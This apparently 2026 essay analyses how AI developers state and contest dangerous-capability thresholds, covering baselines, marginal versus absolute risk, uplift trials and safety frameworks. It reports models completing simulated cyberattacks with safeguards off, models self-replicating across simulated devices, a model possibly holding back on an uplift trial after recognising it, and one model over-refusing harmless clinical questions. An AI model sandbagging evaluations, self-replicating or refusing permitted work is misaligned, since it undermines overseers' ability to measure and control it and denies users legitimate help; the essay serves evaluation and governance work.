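Anthropic's April claim was about a lead over other models, and such leads shrink over time. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Each attempt at "The Last Ones"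 cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. According to Aspen Digital, the security company XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months sooner.

Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed in mid-July. The British institute tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But on average it reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

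The gap was much wider for exploits. On 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, the leading models built a complete exploit for 20 on average, and Kimi K3 built none. These results are as of August, and later open models may have done better. The results fit the grades above, since the cheap models had come closest on the tasks where AISLE's evidence was strongest.

The leading models also improved. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in three. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulation yet in every run they completed. That network has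 stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capability but not whether the public versions would agree to carry out such attacks.

A test of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April has to use the models that people had in April. An open model that matches Mythos Preview today would not refute it. The claim about Sycamore likewise concerned a fixed task and the computers of 2019, so a refutation had to show that those computers, or ones like them, could do the task. AISLE's results still matter because it tested models that were available in April.

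### When critics dispute the task

Six months later, Anthropic issued another warning, and this time the critics did not dispute the baseline. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued on 12 October that small models may be "months away" from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. Such a program would be difficult to stop because turning off one central machine would not be enough.

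They had tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another experiment, models tried to spread through a network of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiments had shown no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered them to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer for The Register made similar objections. The simulated devices had an entry point that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices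 were too small for it. Anthropic had disclosed both facts and, because of them, had called its success rate an upper bound.

The critics could have challenged the baseline, since ordinary computer worms have copied themselves between machines for decades without any AI. Zhou and Freeman's answer was that an AI could work out unfamiliar devices by itself, and the hardware experiment gives this some support. But a comparison with older worms could not settle Kurtzer's complaint, which was that Anthropic had measured something other than what it warned about.

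He was right about the experiments. No single test had a small model run on the devices, break into others and copy itself onward. The objection is therefore at most a challenge on LaRose's scale, because it casts doubt on the experiment without showing that the conclusion is false. Anthropic had also made a forecast, not a claim about existing small models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on the copying task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Anyone can soon test this prediction by giving the newest small models the same task. Answering Kurtzer would take a different experiment in which the model runs on the devices themselves and has to get past a login.

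## When a stronger baseline does not mean less danger

When a classical cluster of graphics processors caught up with Sycamore at sampling from random circuits, Google's claim became weaker, but nobody became less safe. With a dangerous AI capability, the baseline is itself a way of doing harm. If critics prove that a free model can already help people make a weapon, the newer model adds less danger than its developer said, but the existing danger is greater than people thought.

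Suppose that 10% of the people who attempt some harmful task succeed without AI and 40% succeed with a company's new model, so the model seems to add 30 percentage points. Someone then shows that 35% succeed with an open-weight model. The company can now fairly say that its model adds only 5 points. But the success rate without the new model is already 35% rather than 10%, and withholding the new model would not lower it.

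The same applies to the dispute over Claude Mythos. If AISLE had been entirely right that cheap models could do what Mythos Preview did, Anthropic would have had less reason to restrict its model, even though everyone running a server would have had more reason to worry.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The 5 points measure marginal risk, the danger a system adds to what already exists. Absolute risk is the total danger that exists with the system, which in the example corresponds to the 40%. (Success rates are only a stand-in, since risk also depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does.)

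The idea of marginal risk in AI comes largely from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they asked how much open-weight models increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method: specifying the threat, estimating the risk that exists without open models, estimating the defences that exist without them, presenting evidence of the added risk, considering how hard it would be to defend against, and stating the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk for most of them. Researchers disagreed partly because they covered different steps.

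The main reason to care about marginal risk is that a developer deciding whether to release a model controls only what the release changes. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems that replace an existing process. The true outcomes are often delayed, unknowable or expensive to collect, so the paper compares the new system with the old one.

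*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal thresholds for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, with the increase stated in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Uplift trials that report only a ratio have the same problem, since a model that triples the success rate might raise it from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 10% to 30%.

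The case for judging AI by its absolute risk is that the public bears the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with older industries that set limits on absolute risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. European transport regulation does compare a new system with the existing state of the art, and requires it to be no more dangerous, but existing railways are already fairly safe.

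The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects to marginal-risk arguments with the example of a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous for research and runs a 1% monthly risk of starting a pandemic. Few people would excuse the laboratory on the grounds that others were just as careless. One commenter argued that with three to ten leading AI developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another comment gave a counterexample in which three developers each pose an independent 80% risk. With two such developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and a third raises it to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The third developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total, although it is just as reckless as the others.

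When the existing risk is low, however, a second model adds almost all of the risk it would pose alone. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double that chance. If the risks are independent, the total is 1.99%, so the second model's marginal risk is 0.99 percentage points. A developer can therefore call its share of such a risk negligible only when the total is already very high.

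### Four small steps

Marginal risk is also misleading when the baseline moves. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an uplift of 15 percentage points over the best model already available, and each of four successive models adds 8 points.

| | Success rate | Gain over the previous baseline | Gain over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | – | – |
| First model | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
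| Second model | 26% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Third model | 34% | 8 points | 24 points |
| Fourth model | 42% | 8 points | 32 points |

No model crosses the threshold, but the success rate has more than quadrupled. This can happen even when the models come from different companies, because each developer can count its rivals' latest releases as part of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe compared with its baseline while the combined danger becomes unacceptable. It also found that developers were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they meant.

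The usual reply is to use a baseline from a fixed date. The second model gains 16 points over the original 10%, so it crosses the threshold. OpenAI's biological threshold and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons both refer to dated baselines.

Fixing the baseline's date also reduces the number of participants a trial needs. By the formula used earlier for Active Site's trial, detecting the step from 34% to 42% would take about 450 people in each group, while detecting the whole rise from 10% to 42% would take about 20. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, ordinary-sized trials could therefore find "no significant uplift" four times in a row during that rise.

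Fixing the date has drawbacks. Once the second model has crossed the threshold, every later one will too, so the result no longer helps anyone decide whether withholding a particular model would do any good. Evaluators also have to keep AI out of the control group, which gets harder each year. Finally, someone has to choose the date, and a company that moved its baseline from 2021 to 2026 would no longer count the uplift accumulated over those five years.

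*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search. It rejects comparison with every available model, because models without adequate safeguards are already widespread and would make almost any new model look acceptable. Using standard tools as the baseline is sensible for deciding whether AI has become dangerous. But a developer still needs the moving baseline of available models to decide whether one more release matters, so it should report both comparisons.

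### When a rival has already released

The moving baseline can affect safeguards directly. Williams and colleagues counted at least six organisations, of the thirteen that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, that referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The table gives the relevant wording from the developers' texts.

| Developer | Text | What other companies' models can change |
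|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards it requires, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google | September 2025 | Its security level, if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether its model reaches the "critical" threshold at all |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Its assessment of a model's capability, which takes account of open-weight models |
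| Amazon | February 2025 | Whether uplift is "material", since the comparison is with public research and tools |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Whether it goes ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high |

OpenAI sets four conditions for adjusting its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the company with the weakest safeguards, but it would still allow several careful companies to lower theirs to just above the most careless company's.

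Under Meta's wording, its model is critical only if the threatened event "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally capable models, neither model would be critical, because removing one would still leave the other.

Anthropic rewrote its policy on this point in February 2026. It says its previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet.

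Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised the change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence its author published in a personal capacity, replies that earlier versions always allowed for this. The May 2025 version, which Williams and colleagues quote, supports that reply. It said that if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. So Anthropic's commitment was never as unconditional as its new policy suggests, but the new policy takes the former exception as its starting point.

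The new policy does make this argument harder to use without disclosing it. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Under the policy, if Anthropic instead clearly leads with a model that has crossed its AI research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

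Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the company's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk in its August report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises a company would break, but worried that others would use Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

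All these clauses assume that matching a rival's weak safeguards adds little risk. Williams and colleagues argue that, for misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. The assumption fails for accidents such as harmful medical advice, because each additional model exposes more users to them. The developer also has to judge the rival's model and safeguards from outside, though it often struggles to assess its own.

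As a partial remedy, Stelling and colleagues suggest that each company state how much risk it would tolerate, so that outsiders could see when it lowered its standards. A clause that refers only to competitors gives outsiders no fixed standard to check against, because the company's standard falls whenever its competitors' standards do.

### Errors that cost different amounts

If Google overstated its speed-up, it risked embarrassment. A developer that wrongly rules out a dangerous capability may contribute to many deaths, while one that wrongly rules it in pays for safeguards it did not need. Let C be the cost of unnecessary safeguards, L the cost of leaving them off a model that needed them, and p the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Safeguards are worth having when

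p > C / (C + L).

If the second mistake is 50 times as harmful as the first, the developer should act once the probability passes about 2%. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for CB-1 fit this reasoning, as does OpenAI's response to its preliminary evidence about Astra, which was to treat its work on monitoring and containment as more urgent.

Safety evaluators should therefore read LaRose's grades differently. A challenge is his weakest grade, but a credible challenge to a rule-out claim can easily raise the probability above 2%, which is enough to justify safeguards. An equally weak challenge to a rule-in claim should not be enough to remove them. Not every precaution is worthwhile, though, because C can be large too. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 refused harmless questions about clinical samples, and such refusals make a model less useful to people who work on treatments and vaccines.

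### Claims that outsiders cannot rerun

Sycamore's challengers worked from the circuits and strings that Google had released, but a developer cannot safely publish a set of weapons problems or the plans its test subjects wrote. Anthropic's substitute is to show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees. Outside reviewers must also see it when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge. These reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, but they cannot try a better method on the original task, as Pan and Zhang did.

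Outsiders also lack an agreed measure. Everyone in the Sycamore dispute could cite a cross-entropy score, even if it was flawed. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) combines several tests that measure different things. Leading models score about 52% on a virology troubleshooting test where experts score about 22%, and Mythos beat at least three-quarters of the human participants on a biological design task. But Claude Opus 4.6's results dipped in an uplift trial, possibly because the model recognised the trial and held back. The paper also lists whether each model has crossed its threshold, but this relies on each company's judgement against a threshold it set itself.

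Choosing one official score would not solve this. People learned to raise the cross-entropy score without simulating the circuit, and a developer could similarly train a model to score well on the chosen biology test. Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in 2024 partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. The drawback is that critics can no longer point to a number the company promised in advance.

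### No theory of how hard the task is

Google could respond to a faster classical method by adding qubits, because theorists expected the classical work to grow exponentially with each one added. AI evaluators have no such theory, so nobody can calculate how much harder a biology task must be before a search engine stops helping, or how much a better setup could add to a model's score.

Trends across past models offer some guidance, but little about how one model will perform on one dangerous task. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold, measured by the scale of training. Anthropic removed the figure in 2024 because evaluation science was "not currently mature enough" to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. When a rule-in claim fails, evaluators therefore have no equivalent of adding qubits, and they have to design a new test to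 see whether the claim holds.

AI evaluators also have much less time than the physicists had. Sycamore's 2019 task had not changed by 2024, so a slow rebuttal still addressed the original claim. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, not counting recruitment and analysis, which is about as long as the gap between Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic found in 2024 that a three-month evaluation schedule led to rushed elicitation, so it extended the interval to six months. It now publishes full risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, and adds a shorter analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable.

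A late result is still useful for open-weight models, which stay in circulation. If a trial finds substantial uplift a year after release, governments and later developers will learn how dangerous the baseline has become.

### Which thresholds need a baseline

These differences affect whether developers should pair every threshold with a strengthened baseline or only those worded as uplift. The argument for pairing them all is that capability is only a proxy for danger, since a model can pass a hard test and add nothing to what a determined person could already do. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether an impressive result shows added danger, and a company can easily advertise its model as frighteningly good. Strengthened baselines also benefit the public because they are the best available evidence of how much harm people can do with the tools they already have.

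But some dangers have no earlier version to compare with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates a scenario's risk without language models before adding them, but notes that this works differently for loss of control, where "there is no 'baseline'". Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers a danger of this kind, in which a company's own systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. An evaluator could compare the model with a malicious employee, but finding that an employee could do the same damage would not make the model safe, because the company would have to guard against both.

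Compulsory pairing would also take time and money, and a developer that had to finish a large trial before acting might leave a model unprotected for months. It would give companies more comparisons to cite when they wanted to relax their safeguards, and the easiest way to show that a model adds little is to point to someone else's careless release.

A capability claim should require a baseline only where the threshold is worded as uplift, including vague phrases such as "significantly help". Such a claim has no definite meaning until someone states and tests the baseline. Most of the biological thresholds and many of the cyber ones are worded this way. For misalignment, developers should measure what the system can do and how well they can contain it. A baseline may still be worth reporting, but it should not decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

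Even for uplift, a stronger baseline should determine only how much the model adds. In the opening example, the open-weight model cut the company's contribution from 30 points to 5. That justifies correcting the claim, but it doesn't justify removing safeguards while 35% of the people attempting the task can already succeed, unless the company can also show that those safeguards prevent almost no harm.

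## Writing a threshold claim that can be contested

A threshold claim stated as uplift compares two scores, and critics can challenge either one. A developer can make those challenges informative by settling eight questions in order, most of them before testing starts. If the developer leaves any of them open, it and its critics can run sound tests and still reach opposite conclusions.

An invented example shows how. A company has set a threshold of 15 percentage points of uplift for beginners, measured on a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Over a year, different teams obtain these success rates, all of them invented:

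| What the beginners use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The internet | 10% |
| The internet and an open-weight model with good scaffolding | 22% |
| The company's new model as shipped | 30% |
| The company's new model, fully elicited | 41% |

"As shipped" means the company's ordinary product. "Fully elicited" means that people have practised with the model, its refusals are turned off, and it runs in scaffolding built for the task.

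### Fix the task, the user and the score

Before choosing a task, the company should know which decision the result will inform. INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, recommends starting there when time and money are short, according to a summary by UK AISI. Here the decision is whether to put stricter safeguards on biology questions. The company then specifies that the users are adults with one university biology course and no laboratory experience, and that they get 40 hours. The score is the share who finish, as judged by assessors who don't know what tools each person had.

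If a threshold doesn't specify how many users must succeed, nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Wording such as "fifteen more successes per 100 beginners" would remove this ambiguity.

Gupta and colleagues also defined "non-expert" precisely in Amazon's study. Participants who planned biological attacks had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a major or minor in the subject. The researchers excluded people with no training because they thought such people could not act on a model's advice, and more skilled people because they thought they would not need it. A critic can dispute those limits by arguing, for example, that a model would help graduates more than beginners, and another study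 could test that.

A bad score can often be recognized by its failure to distinguish things that should differ. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a case from OpenAI's report on its o3 model, in which o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. When the test's designers required both models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

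Two of Amazon's supporting criteria had a similar weakness. One required expert-level instruction in at least 10% of the model-assisted cases, and the other required some technical instruction in more than 70%. All four kinds of weapon met both, so neither criterion could change a verdict.

### Name the baseline and its date

The company defines its baseline as "the internet and any open-weight model available on 1 September 2026", so the 22% figure in the example applies. If it had written "existing tools", it could have defended 10% equally well.

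A missing baseline is easy to spot when a report compares a model only with its predecessors. Reed and colleagues found this in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers could see that the model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not how worrying that was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model came out ahead on three tests and about level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version.)

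*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It calls the problem of a moving baseline a "ratcheting" effect. Including a date in the wording of a threshold claim prevents this.

### Strengthen both sides

The company should set a budget for improving the baseline before it sees any scores, and put comparable effort into eliciting its own model's capabilities. The example's four possible pairings show why.

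| | Against the internet (10%) | Against the internet and the scaffolded open model (22%) |
|---|---|---|
| New model as shipped (30%) | 20 points, over the threshold | 8 points, under |
| New model fully elicited (41%) | 31 points, over | 19 points, over |

Suppose the company first compares its product with the internet and reports a gain of 20 points. A critic then builds scaffolding for an open model, which raises the baseline to 22% and reduces the gain to 8 points. An outside team then builds scaffolding for the new model, and the gain rises to 19 points. The verdict on whether the new model crosses the threshold has changed twice, although everyone tested the same model.

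The critic's measurement was correct, but it compared a scaffolded model with an unscaffolded one. The company's first test had understated the baseline's score by 12 points and the new model's by 11. These errors nearly cancelled by chance, and the critic corrected only one of them. If full elicitation had raised the new model only to 33%, the matched comparison would have given 11 points and the critic's verdict would have been right.

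Comparable effort means giving participants the same hours, tools and practice, and spending similar engineering time on the software. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, treats elicitation experiments as part of preparing an automated evaluation, before coding it. An open-weight baseline needs the same preparation.

People working without a model also need a fair chance to do well, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how much time participants had, what resources they could use and how the researchers motivated them.

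If the company keeps records, they can show whether it put more work into the new model than into the open model used as the baseline. A report might list 20 weeks of engineering on the new model and none on the open one, or the baseline's scores might still have been rising when work on it stopped. The company should therefore log both models' scores after each round of improvements.

The company should publish the 41% along with the 19-point gain, because the same gain could take beginners from 1% to 20% or from 60% to 79%, and those cases call for different precautions. The 41% also stays the same if a better open model later shrinks the gain. The 30% for the ordinary product is not a substitute, because it understates what determined users could do.

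*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with AI, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The AI's own score would show how much of its ability the participants had left unused.

### State the margin

The company also has to say how sure it must be that the gain is on one side of 15 points. With n people in each group and success rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the measured gain by about

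1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

With 100 people per group, the 19-point gain has an interval from 6 to 32 points, and the critic's 8-point gain has one from −4 to 20. Both intervals include 15, so neither result shows whether the true gain is over or under the threshold. The company should allow three verdicts: over the threshold if the whole interval lies above 15, under it if the whole interval lies below 15, and undecided otherwise. Of the four pairings, only the 31-point one would give a definite verdict with groups of this size.

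Confirming a result close to a threshold takes a larger sample. By the formula used for Active Site's trial, if the true gain is 19 points, a trial needs about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gain is above zero, and about 1,600 per group for the same chance of showing that it is above 15.

Gupta and colleagues avoided that expense by requiring the measured rise to be significantly above zero and at least 10% of the scale. A measured rise of 12%, with an interval from 8% to 16%, would pass, although the true rise might be below 10%. Their rule is stricter in another way, because it corrects for testing many scores. If the invented trial had tested 30 scores, each would have needed a p-value below 0.0017, and the 19-point gain, at about 0.004, would have failed. A developer can reasonably choose either kind of rule, but it must choose before seeing the results. If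 its report gives the gain without an interval, the developer probably didn't choose a rule in advance.

### Publish or escrow the material

The company can safely publish the four scores, the group sizes, the time limits and the log of improvements. It should put anything hazardous, including the participants' transcripts and the scaffolding, in escrow with an independent body that lets approved critics work with it.

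The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts information about biological evaluations into three tiers. Methods of analysis, main findings and limitations are public. Full threat models and detailed methods go to trusted networks, while specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private. For many of these items, the tier may depend on the result. That is sensible for security, but if companies publish details mainly when the results are reassuring, the public record will make models look safer than the complete record would.

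Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details from its report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement. The statement confirms that someone outside the developer has seen the evidence. Escrow also lets a critic try a better method on the original task. Without escrow, critics can only argue about the developer's wording or run a different test.

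### Let an outside team attack both sides

An outside team should then try to raise both the 22% and the 41%. SecureBio, which tests models before release, has published rules that would suit this work. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and accepts no funding that depends on its results. It also keeps some tasks entirely to itself and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others. Developers can have confidential business information removed from its public reports, but not unfavourable findings.

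Those rules mainly protect the new model's side of the comparison. The team also needs a separate budget for testing the baseline, and the same fee whether its results raise or lower the estimated gain. Otherwise it will concentrate on whatever its client cares about, and its report may describe ten ways of prompting the new model and one default prompt for the open one. If a well-funded team could raise the open model only to 24% and the new one to 42%, the gain would be 18 points. The company could then say that people had tried both to raise and to lower its estimate, and had moved it by one point.

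### Decide in advance what would reopen the decision

With the new model at 41%, the gain drops below 15 points once the baseline passes 26%. The company can publish that 26% figure and promise to reopen its rule-in claim if a completed trial puts the baseline above it. If it had instead used the 8-point comparison to claim that it was under the threshold, it would have needed to publish a limit of 37% for the new model, and the outside team's 41% result would have required it to reopen the claim immediately.

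McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. Reed and colleagues examined three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and found no such concrete conditions in any of them. A developer that hasn't stated what evidence would change its conclusion can respond to each critic by adding a new requirement.

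The claim should also have an expiry date. McCaslin and colleagues want a forecast of how much a model might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if its weights will be public. The company could set its claim to expire at the end of that period.

### While a dispute is open

Suppose the company has added safeguards because of its 20-point result, and the critic then reports an 8-point result. The safeguards should stay on until someone has finished the matched comparison. If the company had removed them straight away, beginners would have had unrestricted access to a model with which 41% of them could succeed. When someone credibly challenges a rule-out claim, the developer should introduce stricter safeguards at once and postpone anything it can't undo, such as releasing the weights.

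The developer also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days for automated tests and six months for trials with people. If the deadline passes without an answer, the safeguards should stay and the decision should go to the board, because otherwise a developer could win any dispute by waiting. But open-ended restrictions are unfair to legitimate users, so the developer should commit the money for the deciding test when the dispute begins.

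The decision should belong to a named person who can block a release and is not responsible for launching the product. Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. The median company scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, but its framework describes the group's role as making recommendations. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. This gives the trust some control over the evidence, but less power than a veto would.

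OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows how a company can act while a threshold question is still open. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It immediately began introducing isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, and it paused work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

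Eleven days later, much of that work was still on hold. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. A separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face contributed to these decisions. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and announced its release with stronger protections. OpenAI had planned to give a group of testers first access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

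OpenAI was right to act as though the model had crossed the threshold while it was still checking. It applied the same principle to individual alarms, expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But the company made the largest training run conditional on further evidence without giving a date, and it both raised the question of whether the model had crossed the threshold and announced the answer. Its earlier statement that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing did not commit it to letting them decide.

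Four weeks was enough partly because software can run most cybersecurity tests. Settling a biological dispute might require another laboratory trial, and the safeguards have to work in the meantime. One of the Active Site researchers argued in an essay for METR that developers should build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took months to develop.

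### How existing practice compares

That essay also proposes that developers keep running benchmarks on every new model, while researchers run a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. The table compares this proposal, Amazon's criteria and STREAM with the eight steps.

| Step | Amazon's criteria | STREAM | Trials between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
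| Task, user and score | Fixed in advance | Developer must describe them | Chosen for each trial |
| Baseline and date | Public tools, no date | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out | Chosen for each trial |
| Strengthening the baseline | Not required | Developer must describe participants' time and resources | Not covered |
| Elicitation of the model | Participants use it for a day | Developer must list methods, tools and limits | Recognised as a possible weakness |
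| Margin | At least 10% of the scale, and significant | Developer must give uncertainty and explain what scores would mean | Not set |
| Publication or escrow | Methods and results published | Third-party statement for sensitive details | Transparent methods, predictions registered in advance |
| Outside attack on both sides | Not required | Not required | Not required, though public institutes could run trials |
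| Reopening the decision | Retest after adding safeguards | Developer must say what would have changed its conclusion | New trial about every six months |

Amazon's criteria are the strongest of the three on deciding things in advance. They also include a check on absolute danger, which compares experts' estimates of whether the model-assisted plans would work with the success rate of real plots. Oddly, this makes the check easier to pass in fields where attackers have usually failed. Chemical plans needed an estimated 55% chance of delivering a weapon, but radiological plans needed only 7%, because just three of 42 past radiological plots had got that far. The radiological plans passed with 23%.

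STREAM has 28 criteria, ranging from how a test works to how long staff had to consider the results. It applies to benchmarks rather than uplift trials, and only to how well they are reported. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, although readers would at least be able to see the flaws. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria they counted were partly or fully met by at least one of the three reports. No single evaluation in the Gemini report met more than five, so developers could improve a good deal just by copying one another's reporting practices.

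The essay acknowledges that regularly scheduled trials suit only releases a company can reverse. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so the trial has to come before it.

### What the procedure costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. METR published that figure alongside the costs of two leading biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is cheap to rerun on a new model, but it loses much of its value for ruling out danger once models outperform experts on it, which often happens within months. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, and several developers could split the cost. The essay argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

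Amazon's study took a lot of work to recruit participants and assess their plans. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. Those participants produced about 700 plans, and at least four experts assessed each one, for a total of roughly 2,800 assessments or more.

Other steps require far fewer resources. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers could meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences. Strengthening a software baseline can also be cheap, as AISLE showed by spending under $100 on its scans and tests. Keeping safeguards on during a dispute uses computing power continuously, and OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20% of the computing power it was monitoring.

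Precision is the most expensive part. The invented company would need a trial of 3,200 people to show reliably that a 19-point gain exceeds 15 points, which would cost about $40 million at Active Site's average cost per person. The real figure would be lower because much of a trial's cost is fixed, but few developers would pay even $20 million to test one threshold.

The company should therefore start with the cheapest comparison that could settle the question. A gain clearly below 15 points for the fully elicited model against the internet alone would rule the capability out, and a gain clearly above 15 points for the ordinary product against the strongest baseline would rule it in. In the example, those tests give 31 and 8 points respectively, so neither settles the question, and the company must pay for the matched comparison. If the largest matched comparison it can afford is still inconclusive,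 it should keep the safeguards on and publish the interval.
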